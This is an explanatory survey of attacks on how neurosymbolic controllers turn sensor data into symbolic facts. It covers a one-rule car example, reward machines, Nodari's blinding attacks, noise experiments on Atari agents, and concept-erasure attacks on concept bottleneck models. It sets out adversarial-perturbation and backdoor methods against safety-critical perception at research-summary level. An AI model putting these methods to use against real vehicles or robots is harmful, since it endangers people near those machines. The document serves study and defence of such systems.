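# Attacks on the perception-to-symbol interface of neurosymbolic controllers

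## What is a neurosymbolic controller, and where do its symbols come from?

A neurosymbolic controller chooses actions for a machine in two stages. First, neural networks, which are functions with many parameters fitted to example data during training, turn sensor readings into named facts such as "obstacle ahead". Explicit rules then turn those facts into an action. The machine may be a car, a robot arm or a simulated player in a video game.

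Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues formally defined this arrangement in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. Their "neural-symbolic agent" observes the world through a neural network and selects actions through traditional control logic. Each action changes the environment, the network produces a new percept, and the logic uses that percept to pick the next action. One of their examples is an autonomous vehicle, which can interpret its camera images with a network and decide the steering angle symbolically.

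Neurosymbolic controllers appeal mostly because people can read, check and correct the second stage. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, proposed such controllers for factory and household robots in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*. They object that models that go straight from camera to motor command offer few ways to state or audit what a robot must not do.

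But the rules act on whatever facts the network supplies. If an attacker can make the network classify the road as clear while a pedestrian is standing in it, the car will drive on even though the rules work exactly as written. The weak point is the perception-to-symbol interface, where the network's outputs become the facts that the rules use.

### A car with one rule

Take a car that follows a single rule: go if the light is green and no obstacle is ahead. In the notation of logic programming the rule is

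`go ← green_light ∧ ¬obstacle_ahead`

where the arrow means "holds if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". When `go` does not hold, the car stops.

`green_light` and `obstacle_ahead` are predicates, which are named statements that the rules treat as true, false or probable. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar et al., 2025) defines a predicate as a name, an ordered list of arguments (the objects it is about), and a classifier that takes the state of the world and returns true or false. The car's behaviour depends on the classifier, but a person reading the rule sees only the name and the arguments.

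Grounding means using sensor data to assign truth values or probabilities to predicates. A concept detector is a neural network that does this for one or more predicates. The symbolic program is the readable part of the controller that takes those values as input, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, an automaton or a planner.

"Ground" also has an older sense in logic programming, which can confuse newcomers to this literature. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* that an expression is ground when it contains no variables, so `holding(bowl)` is ground but `holding(X)` is not. Replacing `X` with `bowl` is enough to make the expression ground, but finding out whether the robot is holding the bowl requires sensor evidence, which an attacker can tamper with.

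The right test for a predicate can be hard to define even without an attacker. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, looked at the relation "left of" in three Atari video games. In *Kangaroo*, the player counts as left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. In *Seaquest*, height makes no difference, and in *Skiing*, the comparison is with the midpoint between two flags. Earlier systems in this line of work relied on experts to write a separate test for each game. GRAIL learns the tests from play, starting from a language model's rough version of each concept.

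A controller also needs a convention for missing information. Classical planners usually make the closed-world assumption, meaning that the state lists the true predicates and any predicate not on the list is false. Athalye and colleagues let their detector answer "unknown" and then count that answer as false. Because the car's rule negates `obstacle_ahead`, a detector that reports nothing has the same effect as one that reports a clear road.

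### The chain from input to output

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the whole chain in one line, here slightly simplified:

x → p(z | x) → K(z, c) → y

The input x is the sensor data, such as a camera image. An assignment z is a choice of value for every concept, such as "light green, no obstacle", and p(z | x) is the probability that the concept detector assigns to z given x. K is the symbolic program. The context c is any information K uses that does not come from x, and some tasks have none. The output y is the answer or action.

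When the detector supplies probabilities, the program has to combine them. Corallo and colleagues use the formula

P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[K(z, c) ⊨ y]

in which the bracketed term equals 1 if the program derives y from z and c, and 0 if it does not. In words: go through every possible assignment of the concepts, keep those from which the rules yield y, and add up their probabilities. The system then outputs the y with the highest total.

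The car's two yes-or-no concepts have four possible assignments, and only "green, no obstacle" leads to `go`. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.95 that the light is green and 0.02 that an obstacle is ahead. If the program treats the two as independent, the probability of `go` is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and the probability of stopping is 0.069. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of the approach. Other formalisms represent concepts that depend on one another.

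Corallo and colleagues also tested a driving task with rules similar to those in the running example. The detector takes an image of a traffic scene and predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts, giving about two million possible assignments. The program uses these concepts to derive four yes-or-no actions: forward, stop, left and right. It derives "forward" only if there is a reason to go, no reason to stop and no obstacle.

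All 21 concepts come from the same image, so an attacker who controls the image could in principle change any of them. The program receives the context c directly, not through the image. In the simplest task in the same study, x is a picture of a handwritten digit, c is a whole number, and y is their sum, so altering the picture can change only one of the two numbers being added. For the car, c might be an entry in a stored map recording that the next junction has a traffic light.

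The Bosch proposal illustrates such a mixture with a factory robot that fastens screws. Each fact in the robot's store has a source and a confidence. The fact that the screw has an M3 thread comes from a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and outputs text), with confidence 0.70. The thread size and material of the hole come from design files, with confidence 1.00, and the limit on tightening force comes from a table that the planner looks up. Someone who interferes with the camera could change the first fact but not the others. The others are safe only if the attacker cannot reach the files and tables, and Corallo and colleagues assume the same of c in their experiments.

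### Four designs

DeepProbLog, the system that Corallo and colleagues attacked, is a programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues built by extending ProbLog. A ProbLog program contains facts with probabilities, plus ordinary rules. For example, suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, either one sets off the alarm, and Mary and John hear it with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The probability that there is a burglary but no earthquake, and that Mary hears the alarm but John doesn't, is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a predicate whose probabilities come from a neural network. In its best-known example, the network reads images of two handwritten digits, and a one-line rule adds them. The training data give only the correct sums, not labels for the individual digits. This saves labelling work but allows reasoning shortcuts, in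 which a model gives right answers even though its concepts have the wrong meanings.

A concept bottleneck model usually gets its concepts more directly, from people who choose a vocabulary and label training images with it. One network learns to predict the concepts from the image, and a second stage predicts the final class from the concepts alone. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the second stage as a network too, so a person may be able to read the concepts but not how the model gets from them to the class. Marra and colleagues regard neural predicates as a similar bottleneck, with the main difference being that many neurosymbolic systems try to do without concept labels. Most concept bottleneck models classify images and don't control anything, so attacks on them are evidence only about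 the detector, the first stage of a neurosymbolic controller.

Delfosse and colleagues applied the idea to control with SCoBots, agents that learn to play Atari games by trial and reward. The agents first extract objects from the last few frames, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed, readable functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns which action to take from these values, and the designers convert it into a decision tree that a person can follow branch by branch. GRAIL uses logical rules instead of a tree. One of its rules moves the player right if the player is left of a ladder. In the main SCoBots experiments, Delfosse and colleagues assumed a working object extractor and fed the agents object data from a separate tool, OCAtari. The results therefore support the readable policy but give little evidence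 of how well it would cope with detection errors.

The fourth design replaces the learned policy with a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which should be true afterwards. In *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model supplies the present state. A template turns each predicate into a question, so that `holding bowl` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the model answers yes or no from the current image. Once the model has filled in the initial state, the planner produces a plan. The model then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. If an answer differs from the expected value, the model fills in the whole state again and the planner makes a new plan. One episode can take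 up to 120 answers, and a single wrong one can corrupt the planner's record of the world.

ViPlan is a benchmark with two settings, coloured blocks and simulated household chores. Athalye and colleagues divided the work in a similar way on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. Their vision-language model also proposed many of the predicates, such as whether a table has nothing on it, after processing a handful of human demonstrations.

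The designs differ in how much uncertainty they pass through the interface. DeepProbLog carries the detector's probabilities through to the output. The Bosch planner would use confidence scores to withhold low-confidence facts. ViPlan's planner receives only a yes or no, with no measure of how uncertain the answer was.

### Where an attacker can act

The vocabulary for attacks comes from the wider study of machine learning security. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, and yet changes the model's prediction to one of the attacker's choosing. The modification itself is the adversarial perturbation. With δ for the perturbation and ε for the limit on its size, the attacker looks for an input

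x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

on which the detector errs. The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. Three are common for images: the number of pixels that change (ℓ0), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2), and the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞). A figure for an attack's success means little without the norm and the limit, because an attacker with no limit could simply swap in a different picture. The limit is there to keep the scene the same for a human observer.

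An attacker can try to make a neurosymbolic controller produce a false predicate or take a wrong action. A false predicate does not guarantee a wrong action. For example, a car that mistakes a red light for green stays stopped if it also detects an obstacle.

NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. These categories were made for learned models, but a neurosymbolic controller also has rules that an attacker may or may not know. An attacker could have read all of the car's rules, perhaps because the maker published them for transparency, and still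 know nothing about the detector's parameters.

An attacker can target three places. At run time, the attacker can alter the input x, for instance by changing pixel values after the camera has recorded them. NIST calls this evasion. The attacker needs some access to the data between the sensor and the detector, which a stranger at the roadside would not normally have.

The attacker can also change the physical signal before the sensor measures it, without breaking into the car's computers. NIST cites stickers on road signs that misled a sign classifier, and printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. Such changes are harder to design than changes to a stored image because they must work at different distances, angles and light levels, and despite the camera's limitations. The attacker can also spoof a sensor by altering the light, laser returns or other signals it measures, so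 that it reports a false scene.

The third place is the training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants examples from which the detector learns to misbehave whenever the input contains a chosen trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the run-time input, since the trigger has to be shown to the trained system. Corallo and colleagues model the attacker as a malicious data supplier who can change some training images and their final labels, but not the context c, the program K or the learning algorithm.

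K stays intact in all three cases. An intruder who could rewrite the rules would not need to deceive the detector, and keeping such intruders out is a job for ordinary computer security.

### Why the interface matters

Suppose the car drives into a pedestrian, and its log shows that the program derived "go" from the symbols "light green" and "no obstacle". The log is a complete and correct account of what the program computed. Marra and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. They suggest using separate methods to examine the network itself, such as identifying circuits inside it.

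Proofs have the same boundary. Wickramarachchi and colleagues say a machine can check their plans "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions". Marra and colleagues say the guarantees of shields, which are components that block actions that violate their safety rules, also depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. In the car example, anyone can verify in a few seconds that the rule never yields `go` while `obstacle_ahead` is true. But whether `obstacle_ahead` is true every time there is an obstacle depends on a network's parameters and on every image the camera might deliver, including images prepared by an attacker.

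## How can one false predicate change what a controller does?

Suppose the car with one rule, `go ← green_light ∧ ¬obstacle_ahead`, approaches a green light while a pedestrian is standing in the road. The concept detector gives `green_light` a probability of 0.98 and `obstacle_ahead` a probability of 0.95. If the program treats the two as independent, then

P(go) = 0.98 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.049

and the car stops. Now an attacker alters the camera image so that the detector's probability for `obstacle_ahead` falls to 0.05. The pedestrian hasn't moved and the light is still green, but

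P(go) = 0.98 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.931

and the car drives on. The program applied its rule correctly both times. A shield that relied on the same predicate would not help.

The attacker could succeed with a smaller change. The program chooses the more probable of going and stopping, so it switches from stopping to going once P(go) passes 0.5, which happens when the probability of an obstacle drops below about 0.49. How hard it is to lower the detector's estimate that far depends on the detector, not on the rule.

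### Decisive and redundant predicates

When predicates are independent, a short formula gives the damage that one of them can do:

change in P(output) = change in P(predicate) × [P(output | predicate true) − P(output | predicate false)]

The term in square brackets measures how much the output depends on this predicate, given the probabilities of the others. For `obstacle_ahead` it is 0 − 0.98 = −0.98, since the car never goes if there is an obstacle and otherwise goes with probability 0.98. The attacker lowered the predicate's probability by 0.90, so P(go) rose by 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882.

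A predicate is decisive when the bracket is close to 1 or −1, and redundant when it is close to 0. The same predicate can change from decisive to redundant from one moment to the next. If the light is red and the detector gives `green_light` a probability of 0.02, the same attack on `obstacle_ahead` raises P(go) from 0.001 to 0.019, and the car stays where it is.

Designers can also build redundancy into the rules. Suppose the car has a camera and a laser scanner, each with its own detector, and brakes if either one reports an obstacle:

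`brake ← obstacle_camera ∨ obstacle_laser`

where ∨ means "or". If both detectors give 0.95 and their errors are independent, P(brake) is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975. If an attacker pushes the camera's figure down to 0.05, P(brake) falls only to 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9525. The attack on the detector is exactly as strong as before, and it achieves almost nothing.

This protection has two limits. First, it works only if the attacker cannot change both predicates. If both fall to 0.05, P(brake) drops to 0.0975. Two predicates computed from the same camera image may therefore give much less protection than two independent ones.

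The other limit is that a rule that resists attempts to hide real obstacles can be easy to trigger with false ones. The table gives P(brake) for three ways of combining sensors. Every sensor starts at 0.95 in the "real obstacle" case and at 0.05 in the "clear road" case, and the attacker then changes one sensor.

| The car brakes if | Real obstacle, no attack | Real obstacle, one sensor pushed to 0.05 | Clear road, no attack | Clear road, one sensor pushed to 0.95 |
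|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.098 | 0.953 |
| both of two sensors report an obstacle | 0.903 | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| at least two of three sensors report an obstacle | 0.993 | 0.907 | 0.007 | 0.093 |

One false report is enough to make the car brake on an empty motorway under the "either" rule, and one missing report is enough to make it hit a pedestrian under the "both" rule. A vote among three sensors resists both attacks, but it requires a third sensor that the attacker can't easily reach.

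The structure of the rules matters as much as the accuracy of the detector. Corallo and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called reachability, the largest share of inputs that one fixed false concept could send to a chosen output. They concluded that the protection symbolic reasoning offers depends strongly on the task's logic.

The decisive predicates in a learned policy can be less obvious than those in the car's rule. Delfosse and colleagues found an example in *Pong*, the video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Their SCoBots agents played well, but the decision tree chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the height of its paddle and the height of the ball have a correlation above 99%, so the tree was using the opponent's paddle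 as a stand-in for the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. For the deep networks, a standard explanation method had highlighted the ball and both paddles as important, which looked sensible. The SCoBots' readable tree, though, made the problem easy to find. After the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects, the agent learned to play both versions of the game.

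Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made similar changes to 17 Atari games, most of which made the games simpler. Every type of agent they tested lost performance, and SCoBots lost the least, at 20%. These experiments changed the games rather than falsifying predicates, but they still give reason to doubt that a designer can guess which inputs a trained policy depends on.

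### Controllers with memory

The car's rule has no memory, so if the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame and finds him in the next, the car brakes a fraction of a second late. A controller that keeps a record of past events can stay wrong for much longer.

Suppose the car slows down when it detects a school-zone sign and keeps to the lower speed until it detects the sign at the end of the zone. If it misses the first sign, it drives through the whole zone without slowing down, even if it interprets every later image correctly.

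A reward machine is a common way to give a learning agent this kind of memory. It is a finite automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, and each state stands for a stage of the task. Researchers introduced reward machines for training, where the automaton determines the agent's reward at each stage. After training, the agent still uses the current state to track its progress.

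Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the update in two steps. After each action, a labelling function L compares the situation before and after and returns the set of events that have just occurred. A transition function δ then uses those events to pick the next state:

σ_t = L(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

u_{t+1} = δ(u_t, σ_t)

Here o_t is the agent's observation at time t, a_t its action, σ_t the set of detected events and u_t the state of the reward machine. The labelling function does the grounding, as the concept detector does in the car. Nodari notes that for camera images it would probably be a neural network, perhaps running as a separate program or on another computer.

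Nodari gives a small example of the danger. An agent stands in a hallway between two rooms. Pressing a button in the right-hand room makes a cookie appear in the left-hand room, and the task is to eat the cookie. The reward machine has three states: u₀ (button not yet pressed), u₁ (cookie available) and u₂ (cookie eaten). A trained agent goes right in u₀ and left in u₁. If the agent can observe only the room it is in, the hallway looks the same before and after the button press, so the agent must rely on the reward machine's state to choose which way to go.

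If the labelling function misses the button press, the state remains u₀ and the agent keeps heading for the button although the cookie is already there. If the labelling function wrongly reports a press, the state moves to u₁ and the agent goes left for a cookie that doesn't exist. Nothing in that room will correct the mistake, so the agent can stay there indefinitely. In both cases the automaton and the policy work as designed, but for the wrong stage of the task.

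The mathematical guarantee for reward machines has the same gap as the proofs about the car's rule. Nodari calls a reward machine "perfect" if its current state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the agent's entire history would. With a perfect reward machine, the best policy based on the machine's states is also the best policy for the original task. But a reward machine is perfect only with respect to a particular labelling function, so an attacker who changes that function's output removes the theorem's premise.

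### Nodari's blinding attacks

Nodari presents the master's thesis as the first security analysis of reward machines. The attacker wants the agent to fail at its task and does not try to steer it towards a chosen action. The attacker acts only after training and must be able to intercept the labelling function's output before it reaches the agent. The attack does not change the reward machine, the policy or the images.

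Nodari distinguishes hallucination attacks, which replace the detected events with any set of events, from blinding attacks, which can only remove events. If the agent receives τ(σ) in place of the detected events σ, blinding requires τ(σ) ⊆ σ, so the agent never receives an event that didn't happen. Nodari concentrates on blinding because the attacker needs to know less. To inject a useful false event, the attacker has to know which event would move the automaton from its current state and which move would do the most harm.

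The thesis tests three forms of blinding:

- Random blinding removes some or all of the detected events at random moments. The attacker needs no knowledge of the agent.
- Event-based blinding starts with a period of passive observation. The attacker ranks the outputs by how reliably they occur, how early and how rarely, and then removes the highest-ranked one when it appears.
- Edge-based blinding also requires knowledge of the reward machine's current state. The attacker chooses one transition, which is an edge in a drawing of the automaton, and removes events only when they would trigger it.

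The three test domains share a grid map with a hallway and three rooms, and the agent can observe only the room it occupies. In Cookie World, a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. In Keys World, the agent must find two keys, carry them one at a time and open two doors. In Symbol World, the agent gets an instruction in one room, such as "collect symbol *a* in the north room", and must follow it elsewhere. An episode ends in failure after 500 steps, or sooner in Symbol World if the agent collects a wrong symbol.

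Nodari trained ten agents per domain with a standard method and ten with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress through the reward machine. Without an attack, all the agents used in the tests succeeded every time. But in Keys World only one of the ten standard agents was usable, so the starred figures below describe a single agent. The other nine had learned to walk into walls and wait for the random movements that occur during training to free them.

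The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in failure, out of 1,000 per agent. In each cell, the first number is for standard agents and the second is for agents trained with reward shaping.

| Interference with the detected events | Cookie World | Keys World | Symbol World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal, affecting half of the outputs | 12 / 12 | 59* / 64 | 0 / 0 |
| Random false events, affecting half of the outputs | 55 / 51 | 81* / 79 | 7 / 7 |
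| Event-based blinding, every occurrence | 80 / 21 | 100* / 95 | 70 / 47 |
| Edge-based blinding, every occurrence | 100 / 100 | 100* / 57 | 12 / 11 |
| Edge-based blinding, first run of occurrences only | 0 / 0 | 66* / 4 | 0 / 0 |

The last row comes closest to the case of a single missed event, and its results vary widely. In Cookie World, the brief attack never worked. The agent missed the report of its first button press, moved away, pressed the button again and carried on. It always failed only when the attacker hid every press. In Keys World, removing about 0.2% of the labelling outputs made the standard agent fail in 66% of episodes, but that figure comes from the one usable agent. The ten agents trained with reward shaping failed only 4% of the time under the same kind of attack. One missed event can leave an agent stuck, but the agent can often recover, depending largely on whether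 the event can happen again and whether the policy leads the agent back to it.

In Symbol World, the layout of the automaton limits what an attacker can do. Each of the nine possible instructions has its own transition out of the initial state, so an attacker who blocks one transition can spoil only about one episode in nine, or 11%, which is almost exactly what Nodari measured.

In the same domain, Symbol World, randomly removing events hardly ever made an agent fail, but random false events did so in 7% of episodes. In every one of those failures, the agent had collected a wrong symbol rather than run out of time, and failed episodes were about as short as successful ones. Nodari attributes this to a false instruction arriving before the real one, after which the agent carried out the wrong task efficiently, undisturbed by later noise.

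The strongest attacks were also conspicuous. Event-based blinding that hid every occurrence of its target label changed 89% of standard agents' outputs in Cookie World and all of them in Keys World. The target was always the plain label of an empty room, and removing it seems to have trapped agents where they were. That partly accounts for the high percentages, since an agent that never leaves the hallway keeps producing the same label. A simple check for long stretches without output from the labelling function might catch this attack, though Nodari tested no detector.

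Reward shaping made agents more robust to most of the targeted attacks, but not to random ones. Nodari suggests this may be because shaping shortens the time in which an attack can succeed.

All of this evidence concerns the step from predicate to action. Nodari deleted events directly from the data, and the thesis does not establish whether an attacker could cause the same deletions by altering what a camera records. The tasks are also tiny by robotics standards.

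### What ordinary perception errors do

Detectors make mistakes without any attacker, and several groups have measured how those mistakes affect a symbolic policy. Tests with random errors measure average damage but give little information about the worst case, which an attacker would try to cause. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently each time, the chance that it misses him in a given ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. An attacker would target exactly those ten frames. Real errors do cluster, for instance in fog or at dusk, but they aren't targeted at the decisive predicate at the worst moment.

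Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, ran one such test on an Atari-playing system with two policies. One is a neural network that takes raw pixels, and the other is a set of weighted logical rules that takes a list of detected objects. A third component, the blending module, decides how much each policy counts:

P(action) = β · P_neural(action) + (1 − β) · P_logic(action)

Separate, readable rules determine the weight β. In *Kangaroo*, where monkeys attack the player, one rule gives more weight to the neural policy when a monkey is close, because dodging requires quick reactions. Another gives more weight to the logic policy when nothing is near the player.

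Shindo and colleagues trained the agents on complete object lists, then hid each detected object with a probability between 10% and 50% during testing. Performance fell significantly in their three games. In *Seaquest*, where the player's submarine meets more and more enemies, episodes also became much shorter. They attribute the decline to the blending module, which may give control to the logic policy while an enemy is near.

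This failure is instructive because the pixels still show the monkey, so the neural policy has all the information it needs. Suppose the neural policy would dodge with probability 0.8 and the logic policy with probability 0.1. With β at 0.9, the agent dodges with probability 0.73. If the monkey disappears from the object list and β drops to 0.1, that probability falls to 0.17, because the missing symbol has removed most of the neural policy's influence. In the terms used above, "a monkey is close" is decisive both for the action and for which policy picks it.

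Delfosse and colleagues got a milder result with SCoBots. They gave every object a 5% chance of going undetected and shifted the reported positions at random, typically by about three pixels. In every game tested except *Kangaroo*, the agents learned about as well as they did without noise.

The two results are compatible. The SCoBots agents were trained with the noise and could adapt to it, whereas the BlendRL agents encountered it only after training. The error rate for SCoBots was also lower. In addition, Delfosse and colleagues tested the SCoBots agents while they still chose actions with a neural network, before converting them into readable decision trees. A neural network can react gradually to a position that is slightly off, but a tree switches branches at a fixed threshold. It is unknown whether the trees would have coped as well.

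Both studies started from nearly perfect object data and added artificial errors. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) used a real detector. A network was trained to find objects in the game images without human labels, then a neural policy was trained on the network's output and converted into if-then rules. The scores below are for *Boxing*, in the configuration that produced the best rules. A random player scores 0.1.

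| Source of the object data | Neural policy | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| True objects from the game's memory | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | 65.0 | 51.8 |

The conversion into rules lost less than 2 points with true objects but 13 with the learned detector, on top of the 28 that the neural policy had already lost. Grandien and colleagues call this error accumulation and see it as a drawback of building an agent from separate, readable stages. Their averages come from only five episodes each, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

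In *Pong*, the best rules scored 15.0 with true objects and 14.4 with the learned detector, a very small difference even though the detector missed the ball fairly often. No policy was tested on a third game, *Skiing*, partly because it is hard to learn from its rewards. The detector mistook many trees for the player in that game, an error that would corrupt almost every relation a skiing policy needs.

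When the detector fails to find an object, this design sets the object's properties to zero. Zero is also a possible measurement, so the rules can't distinguish a missing object from a real measurement of zero.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

If labels are unreliable, a controller can avoid committing itself to a single stage of the task. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, developed a method of this kind called PROB-IRM. The agent keeps a probability for every state of the reward machine, which the researchers call its belief. After each step, it updates the belief with the formula

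b_{t+1}(u) = Σ_{u′} Σ_L P(L) · b_t(u′) · 1[δ(u′, L) = u]

The probability that the machine is in state u is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of a previous state u′ and a set of events L that leads to u.

The probabilities of the events come from Bayes' rule, which combines the sensor's report with the sensor's known error rates and with how common the event is. The results can be counterintuitive. Take a sensor that is right 95% of the time, both when the event happens and when it doesn't, and an event that occurs in 5% of steps. If the sensor reports the event, the probability that it really happened is

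(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

because true and false alarms are equally common. If the sensor reports nothing, the probability is about 0.003. In the cookie example, one reported button press would therefore leave the agent evenly split between u₀ and u₁, and it would need further evidence to be confident of either.

PROB-IRM also learns the reward machine, so nobody has to write it by hand. It collects records of past episodes, uses a logic-based learning program to find a reward machine that fits them, and replaces it when new episodes don't fit. To do this, it assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success.

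Parać and colleagues tested the method in a simulated office, where the agent had to fetch coffee, collect coffee and mail, or visit four places in order. They described noise as the probability that a reported event is real, and tried 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. When only the sensors for the first part of the task were noisy, agents that learned their own reward machines often did as well as agents with handwritten ones. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the four-place task. When all the sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, learning was reliable down to about 0.75, but did not finish within 24 hours at 0.5.

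One experiment compared belief tracking with the simpler practice of counting an event as true when its probability exceeds a threshold. When reported events had a probability of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 made learning impossible because no event ever counted as true. A controller that accepts only yes or no from its detector therefore depends on someone having set this threshold correctly.

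PROB-IRM handles random errors at known rates well, but it is much weaker against an attacker, and Parać and colleagues did not test it against one. With the sensor described above, an attacker who suppresses the report of a button press leaves the agent about 99.7% sure that no press occurred. A false report of a press is a little less effective, since a single one brings the agent only to even odds. But the update treats every report as independent evidence, so repeating the false report twice more raises the probability of u₁ to 0.75 and then to 0.875.

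### From image to action in a closed loop

The experiments so far cover separate parts of the chain. In a full test, an attacker would alter the camera images while the controller is running, the detector would turn them into false predicates, a readable logic policy would act on those predicates, and each action would change the next image. A brief literature search found no published experiment of this kind.

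One likely reason is that research on logic policies often takes the grounding for granted. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses logical rules to guide an agent's learning. It assumes that functions that turn states into grounded predicates already exist, and notes that this follows earlier work in the field. The assumption is reasonable for a study of learning, but it leaves out the component an attacker would target.

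The nearest closed-loop experiment tested a planner with no logical rules. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) attacks LeWorldModel, which converts images into lists of numbers and plans by predicting how those numbers will change. In the main task, an agent pushes a block to a position shown in a goal image. Without interference, it succeeded in 87% of 300 episodes. Perturbing the goal image by at most 4/255 of the pixel range cut this to 32%, and perturbing the live camera images within the same limit cut it to 35%.

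The attack on the goal image also steered the planner. The perturbation was meant to make the goal image look to the network like a picture of a different target position. At twice the limit, the block ended up closer to the false target than to the real one in 65% of episodes. When the researchers gave the planner a clean picture of the false target, success on the real task was 18%, so the small perturbation had caused most of the drop in success that swapping the picture could cause.

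So small changes to an image can redirect a planner over a whole sequence of actions, even though it keeps receiving new images and can revise its plan. But LeWorldModel's lists of numbers contain no named predicates, and it has no rules that could keep an error from changing the action, as the two-sensor brake rule does, or prolong the error's effect, as a reward machine can.

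## How easily can concept detectors be fooled?

Nodari's attacker could delete detected events directly, but an attacker who can change only the image has to make the concept detector produce a false output. Most experiments on this step use concept bottleneck models that classify pictures of digits, birds or knees. These experiments test the link from image to concept, and sometimes from concept to class.

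### False concepts behind a correct answer

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, carried out what they call the first systematic study of attacks on concept bottleneck models. Their attacker leaves the model's answer alone and tries to falsify the reasons for it. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that

- changes the reported concepts as much as possible,
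- stays within the limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and
- leaves the predicted class the same.

The detector scores each concept, and the model marks a concept as present if its score reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. An erasure attack pushes a present concept's score below the threshold. An introduction attack pushes an absent concept's score above it, and a confounding attack does both at once.

Sinha and colleagues give the example of an attack on a knee X-ray that leaves the predicted grade of arthritis unchanged but makes the model report severe bone spurs. A doctor might then prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem that doesn't exist. Similarly, if an attacker erases `obstacle_ahead` while the car with one rule is waiting at a red light, the car stays stopped, but its log wrongly shows no obstacle.

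The researchers used three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, the CUB collection of bird photographs (200 species, 112 concepts such as wing colour), and knee X-rays with 10 medical measurements. They drew 500 test images from each and skipped those the model already misclassified or described badly. The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. For the X-rays, where concepts are measurements, it shows how often a value changed by more than 2.

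| Model | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, ordinary attack on the class | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint training | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential training | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid training | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint training with the defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid training with the defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

In sequential training, the detector first learns the concepts from their labels, and the second stage learns to predict the class from the detector's output. In joint training, both stages learn together, so errors in predicting the class also influence the concepts. Hybrid training starts with the concepts alone and later trains both stages. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because the concepts pick up accidental links to the class. But in the confounding attack on X-rays, the average measurement moved more after sequential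 training (1.06) than after joint training (0.57).

An ordinary attack, which ignores the concepts, erased almost none of them (first row of the table), so a developer who tests a model only with such attacks could miss the weakness.

The confounding attack greatly changed the concepts the model detected in bird images without changing the predicted species. Sinha and colleagues measured the change with the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts listed both before and after the attack divided by the number listed at either time. The index was 0.20 for the jointly trained model. At that value, if the model listed 21 concepts before the attack and 21 after it, only about 7 would be on both lists.

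The class can survive this even though the second stage computes it from the concepts, perhaps partly because that stage uses the scores and not the list. A score that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 takes a concept off the list but hardly changes the input to the second stage. The published percentages count how many scores crossed the threshold, not how far they moved, so it is unclear how common such narrow crossings were. In a controller, a narrow crossing would have its full effect on a planner that accepts only yes or no, but would barely affect a program that works with probabilities.

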